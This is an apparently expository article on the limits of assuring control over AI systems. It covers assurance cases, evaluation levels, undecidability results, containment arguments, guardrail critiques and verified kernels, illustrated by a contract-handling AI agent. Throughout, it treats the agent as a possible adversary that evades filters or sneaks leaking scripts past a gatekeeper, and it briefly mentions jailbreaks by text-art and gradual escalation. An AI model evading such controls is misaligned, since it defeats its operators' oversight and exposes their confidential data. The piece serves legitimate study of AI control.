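# Whether Control over AI Systems Can Be Completely Assured: Limits from Security Engineering

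## What it would mean to be certain that a system is under control

Assurance is the part of safety and security engineering concerned with how people come to know that a system will behave as they need it to. Engineers have practised it on aircraft flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems and military computers, and since the 1970s they have argued about how far it can go. The argument now extends to whether any set of safeguards can guarantee what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will and will not do. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use the word "guarantee" to mean quite different things.

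### An agent with confidential files

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its confidential contracts. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can open files, run other programs and send messages as well as answer questions. Staff ask this agent questions about the contracts, and it emails suppliers on their behalf. The company's one firm rule is that the contents of the contracts must not be disclosed outside the company.

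Control here means the company's ability to keep the agent's behaviour within stated limits, including by stopping it. A control measure is a single safeguard that prevents, detects or limits unwanted behaviour. The company might use four: a permission that gives the agent access to only one folder, a filter that blocks outgoing mail containing contract text, a monitor that alerts staff to unusual traffic, and a shutdown switch. Residual risk is the risk that remains with all four in place. For example, the agent could email a contract clause reworded so thoroughly that the filter finds no match.

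A rule like "the contents must not get out" is too vague to check, so engineers need a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. "No message to an outside address may contain eight consecutive words from a file in the folder" is precise, but it would allow a summary, which the company also meant to prevent. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes requirements, which describe the changes a system should bring about in the world, from specifications, which define the behaviour that is supposed to achieve them. Engineers then have to show that the specification captures the requirements, that the implementation matches the specification, and that anything in the implementation which nobody asked for does no harm. The paper gives the example of a project that needs only the trigonometric functions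 from a software library but has to include the whole library. By the same reasoning, a language model contains a great deal that nobody asked for. The company wanted answers about contracts and got a system that can also translate, summarise and write code.

The company also has to write down a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about who or what may act against the system and with what abilities. It might include an outsider who hides instructions in a document that the agent will read. It might also include a dishonest employee, or the agent itself working around the rule. A filter that catches an outsider's clumsy trick may do little against an agent that has learned how the filter works.

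The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. The US Department of Defense (1985), in its criteria for rating secure computers, wanted this base to be as simple as possible, because confidence in it becomes harder to reach as the code grows. Parts outside the base should need no trust. The company's design determines what the base includes. If the company relies on the mail filter, the base consists of the filter and the hardware and software it runs on, and the language model can stay outside (administrators still have to enter the right settings). If it relies on the model having learned not to send contracts, the base includes the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby point out may contain billions of weights, the numbers individually adjusted in training.

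### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize academic and policy writing for often conflating "control" and "oversight". They use "control" for operational measures that people put in place before a system acts or apply while it is acting, and "oversight" for setting policy and reviewing events afterward. By these definitions, the mail filter is control and a weekly review of the agent's logs is oversight. A review on Friday may reveal that a contract went out on Tuesday and lead to a better filter, but it does not bring the contract back.

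Some oversight aims at prevention. Manheim and Homewood's examples are red-teaming, in which people attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, and an alarm that flags anomalies. They argue that neither prevents anything until someone uses a control to act on what it finds. So they would count the monitor in the company's list as oversight, and it contributes to control only when its alarm reaches a person or program that can stop the message in time.

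The choice of system boundary affects the classification. Manheim and Homewood describe a production line with a human inspector at the end. Managers can treat it as a machine plus an overseer, or as a single system that includes the inspector, and Manheim and Homewood want them to state which.

Their account of control is more demanding. It requires either someone to define the limits in advance or a person to judge in real time. They hold that designing controls to limit failures "will be impossible" where the context changes or nobody has constrained the scope of action. Blocking all outside mail is one way to constrain the scope, and it requires the company to understand its network far better than it understands the agent. The difficulty returns when the company wants the agent to write to suppliers without revealing secrets.

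### Being safe and being shown to be safe

Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computing products, define it similarly, as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security requirements.

Engineers set out those grounds in an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to a claim about a system. When the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an assurance case as having claims, which state properties of the system or its surroundings; evidence, which consists of observations, measurements and experiments; and an argument, which leads from the evidence through smaller claims to one top claim. The company's top claim would be that the agent sends no contract contents outside. The smaller claims might be that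 all outgoing traffic passes through the filter, that the filter blocks every message with contract contents, and that the agent cannot alter the filter. A network diagram, test results and a list of access rights would serve as evidence. Most of the work is checking whether the smaller claims together establish the top claim. They do not if the agent can also put entries in a calendar that suppliers can see.

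Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether anyone has good grounds for believing it. The agent might never leak a contract, under any instruction, for as long as the company runs it, though nobody can show this. The company might also have a detailed and persuasive assurance case for an agent that leaks next week because something everyone took for granted was wrong. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looks back on two decades of argument about safety-critical software and draws the same distinction. It says that society's requirements for such software sometimes exceed what engineers can build, but more often exceed what they can demonstrate about an individual product.

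Engineering alone does not settle what the people in charge should do then. Littlewood and Strigini list three options: deploy the system with limited confidence that it meets its requirement, keep it out of service, or set a less stringent requirement, at least early in its life. They regard relaxing a requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and they object to stretching the technical evidence to avoid making that decision.

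### Accidents and attackers

Safety engineers mostly worry about faults that occur at some rate in ordinary use, while security engineers worry about an adversary who searches for the rare input that makes the system fail. A flaw that is tolerable in ordinary use because it rarely causes a failure can therefore be disastrous when an adversary is looking for it.

Suppose a filter's only defect is that it lets contract text through when a message has one odd combination of formatting, which occurs in one ordinary message in a million. An agent that sends 2,000 messages a day will produce that combination about once every 500 days, and most of those messages will contain nothing secret. An attacker who finds the defect can immediately induce the agent to send the most valuable contract in the folder with that formatting, and can repeat the attack the next day. The one-in-a-million rate applies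 only to ordinary mail, so the company can't use it to estimate the risk from mail designed to get through the filter.

Security evaluators therefore tend to describe strength by the effort an attack would take. The Common Criteria term is attack potential, which combines the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation with features of the weakness, such as how long it can be exploited. The two fields overlap somewhat, since the Common Criteria also apply to risks from honest mistakes and from causes that involve no people. They overlap more for an AI agent, because if the threat model counts the agent as a possible adversary, a defect that would count as a rare accident in other software becomes something the agent might find and use.

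### How evaluators grade assurance

Governments had to buy computers long before anyone could settle how much confidence in them was enough, so they examined systems and graded them. In 1967 a US task force began studying how to protect classified files on shared machines. The research and policy that followed led to the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1985. The criteria sort systems into four divisions, with division D for those that fail the evaluation. In division C, users decide who else may read their files, and the higher-rated systems keep audit records. In division B, the system labels information by sensitivity and enforces access rules that users cannot override. Division A adds a verified design.

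Confidence comes mostly from testing in the lower classes and increasingly from analysis of the design in the higher ones. The Department explained that when builders add security to an existing system, the protective part covers nearly all of it, so evaluators cannot analyse that part and can only test it. No test of something so complex is exhaustive, and a later attack might succeed where the testers failed, so such systems had to stay in the lower classes. An agent whose only safeguard is its own training would presumably belong there too, because its protective part is the entire model.

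The Common Criteria now serve a similar purpose with seven evaluation assurance levels. Part 5 (2022) defines them as an increasing scale that balances assurance against the cost and feasibility of getting it.

| Level | Title | What the examination adds | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests and a search for publicly known weaknesses | No grade stated |
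| 2 | Structurally tested | The developer's design information and test results, and a vulnerability analysis | Basic |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and checks on the development environment | Basic |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More design detail and access to the implementation | Enhanced-basic |
| 5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions and a more structured architecture | Moderate |
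| 6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal correspondence between descriptions, and independent confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

A buyer can learn from a level how rigorously evaluators examined the product, but not how likely someone is to break it. None of the seven level definitions contains a failure probability, and level 7 involves a deeper examination than level 6 but assumes the same attacker. Part 1 of the standard also includes a warning that an evaluation has meaning only for the security properties it covered and the methods it used, so a high level for a mail server's login system is no evidence about its content filter. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), keeps the levels. ISO/IEC list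 only updated terminology and the addition of one missing element as the main changes to its catalogue of assurance requirements.

More rigorous examination should find more flaws, so a level 6 product should generally be no easier to break than a level 2 one. But we lack a measure of how much reliability the extra rigour adds. Littlewood and Strigini found the same gap in safety engineering in 2011. Users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, did not agree on how dependable they could claim a system was on the grounds that its builders had followed the recommended practices. No one was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

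Level 7, the top of the scale, is also limited in practice to products whose security functions are tightly focused and suit extensive formal analysis. The company's mail filter might qualify if its designers kept it small. The language model would not qualify on Bloomfield and Rushby's account, because classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of the critical parts, which they consider infeasible for machine learning.

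### Four meanings of "complete"

Even the highest level on a scale of this kind falls short of certainty. Someone who asks for complete assurance could mean at least four things.

The most sweeping form of certainty would come from a procedure that certifies every safe system. Given any agent and a specification, it would answer "safe" if and only if the agent is safe. Never passing a dangerous agent is easy, because a checker can simply reject everything. It is harder to also accept every safe agent, including designs that nobody has thought of yet, and to always reach an answer.

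Proving that one particular system meets its specification is a far narrower task than finding a procedure that can certify any system. The Department of Defense's criteria describe how such a proof works for a security policy. Engineers define what counts as a secure state, establish that the system starts in one, and prove that every permitted step from a secure state leads to another. All later states are then secure, provided that the model's assumptions hold. The company would need a specification precise enough for a mathematical proof and a description that matches the machine it actually runs. It would not need to know anything about other agents, so a proof about this one agent might be possible even if no procedure can certify them all.

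Engineers can also settle for a bound on the probability of failure, held with a stated confidence. Littlewood and Strigini call this a "(claim, confidence) pair". The company might claim with 95 per cent confidence that its filter's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the filter fails on an occasion when the company needs it, is below one in ten thousand. The confidence depends on the evidence, so further testing can raise it without any change to the filter. Littlewood and Strigini add that careful development and verification aim at software with no faults, and so support a probability that the software is perfect rather than a bound on how often imperfect software fails. They criticise standards that blur these two claims.

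The last meaning is that failure is impossible. For this the company would need every assumption behind its proof to be true of the real hardware, a specification that captures everything it meant, a threat model that includes every possible attacker, and administrators who never put a contract in the wrong folder. It can rule out one kind of failure by denying the agent access to the contracts, but then the agent can't do the work the company wanted done. Otherwise, doubts remain about the assumptions and the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini note that such doubts mean even a bound on the probability of failure is "never known to be true with certainty", and a claim that the probability is zero is much stronger and open to the same doubts. An argument that control over AI systems cannot be certain in this sense may well be correct, but it would apply equally to the safety of airliners, which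 regulators certify against a very small permitted rate of catastrophic failure.

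## Whether any general procedure can certify every safe program

Mathematical tools available in the 1930s were enough to prove that no procedure can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones. Since the 1970s, security researchers have found the same limit in access permissions, virus detection and, more recently, AI.

Suppose the company's agent can write programs as well as run them. When staff ask for a calculation across all the contracts, the agent writes a short script, and a gatekeeper program determines from the code alone whether the script may run. The company wants the gatekeeper to reject every script that would send a contract out and approve every other script.

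### The halting problem

Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Determining this is called the halting problem. It is the standard example of an undecidable problem, meaning that no single procedure can solve it correctly in finite time for every case.

Suppose a procedure H could always correctly determine whether a program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H's answer is "stops", G loops forever, and if H's answer is "runs forever", G stops. When G is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer about it. So H is wrong about G, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

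Turing and Church ruled out a method that works for all programs on an idealised machine with unlimited memory and time. Some programs are still predictable. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print the date obviously stops.

Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but there is no general way to confirm that a program will run forever. If there were, a checker could solve the halting problem by alternating between running the program and applying that method, one step at a time, until one of them succeeded.

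### A puzzle followed by a forbidden act

Computer scientists usually prove that a new question is undecidable by showing that anyone who could answer it could also solve the halting problem. They call this a reduction, and it applies to the company's gatekeeper as follows.

For any program M and input w, one can write a script that first simulates M on w, with any mail commands inside M disabled, and then emails a contract to an outside address. The script sends the email only if the simulation finishes, so it leaks a contract if M stops on w and is safe if M runs forever. Writing the script is mechanical, because the added lines are the same for every M.

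Suppose the gatekeeper were right about every script. Anyone could then find out whether M stops on w by writing the script and submitting it. Rejection would mean that M stops, and approval would mean that it runs forever. This would solve the halting problem, so no gatekeeper can always reach an answer and always be right.

The puzzle inside the script can be quite ordinary. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His program tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden act if it reaches an even number that is not such a sum. It is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program will pass any test run the company could afford, yet nobody can currently certify it. A reviewer could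 understand every line and still not know whether it is safe. (Most reviewers would reject it anyway, because a script for adding up contract values has no reason to contain an instruction to email a contract.)

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any yes-or-no property of what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof uses the same kind of script, which silently simulates M on w and then behaves like some program q. If M never stops, the script behaves like a program that never does anything visible. If that silent program lacks the property, we choose a q that has it, and the script has the property exactly when M stops. If the silent program has the property, we choose a q that lacks it, and the script has the property exactly when M runs forever. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

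Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem covers a program's behaviour, not the text of its code. It is easy to check, for example, whether a program's description has at most 100 states. The company can therefore certify some scripts by checking their text. No procedure can determine for every script whether it ever sends mail, but a simple search can determine whether a script contains a mail command. In a language where only that command can send mail, any script without it is safe. The search will also reject some scripts that contain the command but would never reach it.

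### Access rights and viruses

Security researchers encountered undecidability long before anyone applied it to AI. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes the permissions on a shared computer as a table, with a row for each user or running process and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command may test whether certain rights are present and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. It has no loops and does no arithmetic. In one example, a process called Sam creates two files and gives another process, Joe, the right to execute one and read the other.

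Their safety question was whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that did not already contain it. The company would ask something similar before letting its agent share folders with suppliers, since a supplier might share a folder with others, who might pass it on until a competitor could read a contract. Harrison and his co-authors suggested removing trusted users from the table before asking the question, because an owner can always give a file away.

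"Protection in Operating Systems" proved that no algorithm can decide, for every permission system, whether a right can leak. The proof uses a permission table to imitate any computer. A row of users, each owning the next, represents the computer's memory cells, and the rights each user holds over itself record the contents of one cell. The system's commands copy the computer's steps one at a time. A particular right appears in the table exactly when the imitated computer reaches its final state, so an algorithm that could always predict the leak would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Applying the same construction to a universal computer, one that can run any program, gives a single fixed permission system whose safety no algorithm can decide for every starting table.

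Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman did find a restricted case that an algorithm can decide. If each command performs only one operation, any possible leak can occur within a limited number of steps, so a program can try every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that the original proof wrongly ignored the effect of deletions, but they corrected the proof and the result stands. It has little practical use, because with one operation per command a user can't create a file and become its owner in the same step. Harrison and his co-authors called such systems "not terribly realistic".

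Other restrictions give more useful systems. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, mentions a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size. Harrison and colleagues expected some readers to take their theorem too far. They compared it with the problem of deciding whether a programming language's grammar is ambiguous. No algorithm can decide this for every grammar, but people can still write a particular grammar and prove it unambiguous. They wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would only have to work on restricted or individual cases.

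Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, reached a similar result about programs that infect other programs by inserting copies of themselves. *Cure of Computer Viruses*, a page on his website, gives the argument in a few lines of code. Suppose a procedure D correctly identifies viruses. Cohen's program runs D on itself and infects other files only if D classifies it as not a virus. D is then wrong whichever answer it gives, by the same argument as Turing's but with infection in place of stopping.

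Cohen concluded that detection is undecidable whether the detector inspects a program beforehand or watches it run. The protections he could show to work were drastic. Users could stop sharing information or use machines on which nobody can alter a program, such as a system that only displays files. He acknowledged that people who want to benefit from each other's work will not accept isolation. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, accepts the mathematics but writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice even if none can work in theory. A detector that catches nearly every virus in circulation is worth having, but it cannot guarantee protection against an attacker who writes a new virus for one target.

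### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) extended the reduction to AI that far surpasses human intelligence. They asked whether containment would succeed even if someone had written, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable set of strategies for preventing harm to humans.

The argument depends on its definition of containment. Under this definition, a machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. The strategy therefore has to predict harm correctly and let every harmless action through.

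They next assume that the superintelligent machine can run any program on any input, because both the machine and the state of the world it takes as input are arbitrarily complex. They also assume that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans and finishes in finite time. Finally, they assume that simulating another program does no harm by itself because the simulation is isolated from the outside world.

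The rest of the proof follows the pattern of the mail script. They define a program that simulates a machine T on an input I and then performs the harmful operation, so it harms humans exactly when T stops on I. A procedure that could always predict harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. Because a superintelligence could run this program, they conclude that nobody can compute whether to let the superintelligence act.

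We should accept the theorem about predicting harm, given its assumptions. But the conclusion about containment holds only under Alfonseca and colleagues' demanding definition, which requires a strategy to allow everything harmless, so their title claims more than they proved. If the people in charge were willing to block some harmless actions, they would not need perfect predictions. For example, they could prevent the AI from doing any harm by never switching it on, which requires no prediction. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would forgo the technology's enormous potential benefits. That objection is serious, but it concerns what containment would sacrifice and does not show that containment is impossible.

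They also consider the reply that designers could restrict themselves to programs they can verify. They reject it because a superintelligence would be a program in a general-purpose language, with powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as its input, and because we would want it to work on problems like epidemics and climate change, which don't fit within such limits. This is probably right about the methods available when they wrote, but it is an engineering judgement and does not follow from the theorem. Using a general-purpose language does not rule out verification, since the program that only prints the date could be written in one too. The proof requires a system that will run any program while it has the means to do harm. The company could let its agent run any script it likes on a machine with no outside connection, and apply stricter rules to the few programs that can send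 mail.

Their closing discussion is more cautious than the title. They note that people run programs on their phones every day without proof that these won't cause a disaster, and that this seems fine in practice. They doubt that we can assume the same of a superintelligence, and say that computability theory cannot settle the question.

### A theorem about guardrails

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no set of guardrails, the rules and filters that keep an AI system from acting on unacceptable prompts, can withstand every adversarial prompt. He starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. He uses a version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that concerns the length of computer programs.

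The proof fixes a number n and considers the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a prompt and the length is in bits. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. A program can search through all prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement, and then output that prompt. This program consists of some fixed code plus the number n, and writing down n takes few bits (20 for one million). For large n, the program is therefore far shorter than n bits. If it found a proof, it would output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. The search therefore never succeeds, and these true statements have no proof that the checker accepts.

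Vassilev's proof does not support his inference that there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy. The unprovable statements are about how long a program must be to output a prompt, but a guardrail only needs to determine whether the prompt is unacceptable. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the prompts in the proof, and the statements about program length would still be unprovable. Any guardrail stops the prompts in the proof, because Vassilev draws those prompts from a set he defines as the ones the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks.

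He mentions a more relevant statement earlier, that x is an adversarial prompt which the policy deems unacceptable, but the proof never shows that any such statement is unprovable. Even if it did, he would still have to show that the guardrail allows every prompt it cannot prove unacceptable, and operators can set a guardrail to block doubtful prompts. His version for real systems, which limit prompt length, has another flaw. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false. He counts its lack of a proof as satisfying the theorem, although the theorem is supposed to be about true statements.

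Guardrails may well be as fragile as Vassilev believes, but the evidence is empirical. He cites attackers who got past them by using pictures made of text characters and by gradually escalating a conversation. His practical advice, to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and to update the policy, makes sense without the theorem.

### What a checker can confirm

Running a program can confirm that it stops but never that it runs forever, so we might expect a similar imbalance in safety rules. Pérez-Acle works out where this imbalance appears. He imagines a gatekeeper with one rulebook for approving programs and another for rejecting them, and requires finite, machine-checkable evidence for every verdict. For example, the evidence that a program performs a forbidden act could be the number of steps after which it does so, which anyone can check by running the program for that many steps.

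He applies this to three rules: a program must never perform a forbidden act, must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it holds, and must eventually answer every request.

| Rule | Can checkable evidence expose every violation? | Can checkable evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever secret the program holds | No | No |
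| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but in the worst case the check takes about as long as running the program |

Checking whether a script will ever break the prohibition is like the halting problem. Once a script has emailed a contract, the record is proof, but a script that has behaved well for a thousand steps may still email one at the next step.

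Confidentiality is harder because it involves comparing two runs. Suppose we run a script once on each of two versions of a contract. If the runs publish different words at the same point, the script leaks. But suppose one run has published a word and the other has published nothing so far. If the second run stays silent forever, anyone can tell the two contracts apart, so the script leaks. If it publishes the same word later, the script complies, at least under Pérez-Acle's definition, which ignores timing. No finite wait distinguishes the two cases. A finite wait also can't settle whether a script answers every request, since a late answer may still come and there is always another request.

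This affects how the company words its own rule. "No outgoing message may contain eight consecutive words from a contract" is a prohibition, and one message is enough to prove a violation. "Nobody outside may learn anything about the contracts from the agent's output" is closer to confidentiality and to what the company wants, but both compliance and violations are harder to prove.

Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a property of a program's visible behaviour only if a finite record can establish it and nothing the program does later can undo it. "Publishes a signed attestation before acting" is such a property, but properties that require something to happen "never" or "always eventually" are not. He advises rule-writers to use confirmable properties where they can. For example, a company could require a script to register with an audit service before it opens any file, though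 the script may still misbehave after registering.

Adding rules reduces the gap but doesn't close it. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, he describes a program that searches for evidence of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden act if it finds any. The rulebook can't approve this program, since approval would make it unsafe, so the search never ends and the program is safe. Its code is only slightly longer than the rulebook's. In his demonstration with four simple checkers, it took fewer than 950 extra characters.

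Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the mathematics he uses is old, and he credits the argument about prohibitions to Alfonseca and colleagues. He adds a clearer account of which rules fail and in which direction.

### Finite machines and time limits

A common and correct reply to all these results is that real computers are finite, so undecidability does not apply to them. If a script may run for at most an hour, the company can run it for an hour in a sandbox, a sealed environment where its actions have no outside effect, and see whether it tries to send a contract. Even without a time limit, a machine with m bits of memory has only 2^m possible states. After that many steps it must have repeated a state, and from then on it can only repeat the same sequence of states.

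Checking every possible state of a real computer would take too long. A machine with just 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, and a phone has billions of bits. Harrison and colleagues found in 1976 that the permission question becomes decidable if nobody can create new users or files, but that it still belongs to a class of problems that probably need exponential time in the worst case.

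No checker can always reach a correct verdict by reading a program's code faster than by running it. Pérez-Acle shows this by constructing, for a given time limit, a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well within the limit, the program has time to do this, and the prediction is wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take about as long as the program is allowed to run, up to a constant factor. For the same reason, it needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

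Finiteness therefore makes checking possible in principle, but it does not give the company a quick and perfect way to do it. The hour in the sandbox is not enough either, because Pérez-Acle's safety rule concerns a single fixed input. A script that reads today's mail may behave differently with tomorrow's, so the company would have to repeat the run for every input the script might receive.

### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

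None of these proofs shows how common the difficult programs are. Pérez-Acle tried to measure this with 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He ran each program with a limit of between 4 and 4,096 steps and compared the result with the correct answer. He recorded a correct answer only when the program stopped, when it provably repeated itself, or when its code was enough to determine the answer, for example because it contained no forbidden instruction.

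Only 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe, and most of those misbehaved almost immediately. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test passed 2.9 per cent, and a 32-step test passed 0.2 per cent. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

Longer confidentiality tests stopped passing leaky programs, but however long they ran, they still rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on program length. At the two longest limits examined in detail, 1,024 and 4,096 steps, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds. Wherever the test stopped, one run was ahead of the other, so the outputs looked different.

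Pérez-Acle built eight checkers and tested each on a program designed to contradict it, at time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole time limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. Those seven included one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

These figures show that hard cases can be rare among random programs even though an adversary can produce them at will. They don't measure the rate for the company's agent, because a language model does not pick instructions at random, and Pérez-Acle warns that a different mix of programs would give different rates. His error counts also exclude programs that his methods could not label, which likely include the hardest cases. If the company's threat model includes an agent trying to get a script past the gatekeeper, the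 results for the designed programs are more relevant.

### Refusing what cannot be cleared

All the impossibility results above concern a checker that must classify every program correctly. A checker can avoid them by rejecting any program it cannot prove safe. It will reject some safe programs, but it need not accept any dangerous ones.

Pérez-Acle states exactly when this is good enough. The gatekeeper must admit some programs because people need them, and must refuse others because they break the rule. It can do both, and always reach a verdict, if and only if there is a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit safe programs that nobody needs. If the gatekeeper had to admit every safe program, no such list would exist for any of his three rules.

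Engineers already use gatekeepers like this. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, whose verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. Another is proof-carrying code, where each program comes with a safety proof that the receiving computer only has to check. He contrasts these with AI models trained to predict whether code is safe. Such a model is fast, so by his theorems it must be wrong, or give no verdict, on some programs.

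How many safe machines a list excludes depends on how crude it is. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine with three, four and five states. A list that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere excluded every unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five. For confidentiality, a list that admitted only machines that publish nothing did worse, and the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. An exact check was possible for machines this small, so the lists excluded safe machines because they were crude, not because the problem was undecidable. A less crude list would exclude fewer safe machines but take more work to write.

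How much the company loses depends on what staff need the scripts for. If they only want totals, dates and searches, the gatekeeper can admit scripts that read files and return a result to the person who asked, and reject any script with a mail or network command. The company then loses almost nothing. If the scripts themselves have to write to suppliers about the contracts, the useful programs and the dangerous ones look much more alike, and a list that separates them is hard to write. This strategy therefore works least well for the most general agents, which are the ones Alfonseca and colleagues were worried about.

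### Building systems that stop

Designers also choose which programs to build, and don't have to deploy arbitrary ones. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can check every possible AI system. They conclude that engineers should build systems from parts and operations already proved to have the desired property, and above all that these systems should be certain to stop.

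A neural network of the usual kind meets this condition each time it processes an input, because it carries out a fixed number of arithmetic operations. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle test all 2^L inputs. The question is therefore decidable, but answering it this way would take far too long, so Melo and his co-authors suggest a faster method. Engineers write a "judge function", a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The system runs it on every output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. In the company's case, the judge function would be the mail filter, and the default would be to send nothing.

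This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge function, whatever the network does. The paper acknowledges that the main difficulty is writing a good judge function. For instance, the company's eight-word rule would allow a whole clause to be sent in seven-word pieces.

Turning a model into an agent can also remove the guarantee. An agent runs its model in a loop, and the loop may never end even though each pass does. The judge function may then have no final output to evaluate. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also propose giving the AI a goal in which the penalty for continuing grows until it outweighs any reward. The counter looks like the safer choice because it works whatever the agent's goal is. The growing penalty works only if the agent pursues the goal its designers gave it, which is one of the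 things they are trying to verify.

The paper acknowledges that a system that always stops may still be misaligned, and that the check may still take too much computation. It suggests that designers aim for systems with something like 2^80 possibilities to examine rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2^80 is about 10^24, so examining them all would take enormous computing power.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that this only makes individual finite systems checkable. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures. An AI that rewrites itself might turn into any of infinitely many finite systems, Gumbau Mezquita argues, so a certificate for its present form does not cover the next. This is a fair warning about systems that modify themselves freely, but the company does not have to permit that. A machine with fixed memory can hold only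 a limited number of versions of the agent, so the remaining problem is the resources needed to check them. The company can also require a fresh check before each new version runs, and keep the old version in service if the new one fails.

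## What a formal proof guarantees and what it takes for granted

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers can still prove things about a single program designed with the proof in mind. They can keep the program short, avoid constructions that are hard to reason about, and rewrite any part where the proof gets stuck. A formal proof is a series of logical steps, each of which a computer can check, leading from stated assumptions to a conclusion about everything the program can do, including on inputs that nobody thought to try.

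The software around the agent is the company's best candidate for a proof. The company's mail filter protects nothing if the agent can alter it or reach the network another way. Whether the agent can do either depends on the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls memory and devices for all other programs.

### What the developers of seL4 proved

The best-known proof about a kernel is for seL4, which does only the few jobs that ordinary programs cannot safely do. A research team in Australia finished the main proof in 2009. The kernel then had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines.

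The team wrote a specification of what each kernel operation should achieve and matched states of the C program to states of the specification. They proved that any step the program takes from a matched state leads to another matched state in a way the specification allows. The program starts in a matched state, so it never does anything that the specification rules out. The team could then prove security properties of the specification, which is simpler than the code, and carry the results over to the code.

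The seL4 developers have since extended the proofs to the binary code that the processor runs. They have also proved that a program running on the kernel cannot change another program's data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with its access to resources (availability) or learn its information (confidentiality). Some processors and configurations have only some of these proofs.

Suppose the company runs the agent in one compartment and the filter in another, and gives only the filter access to the network. The integrity proof then means that nothing the agent runs can rewrite the filter, even if no one understands the agent's language model. The company still has to set the permissions correctly, because the proof doesn't protect the filter if the agent has write access to its compartment. The proof also covers only the kernel, so the filter may still misjudge a message.

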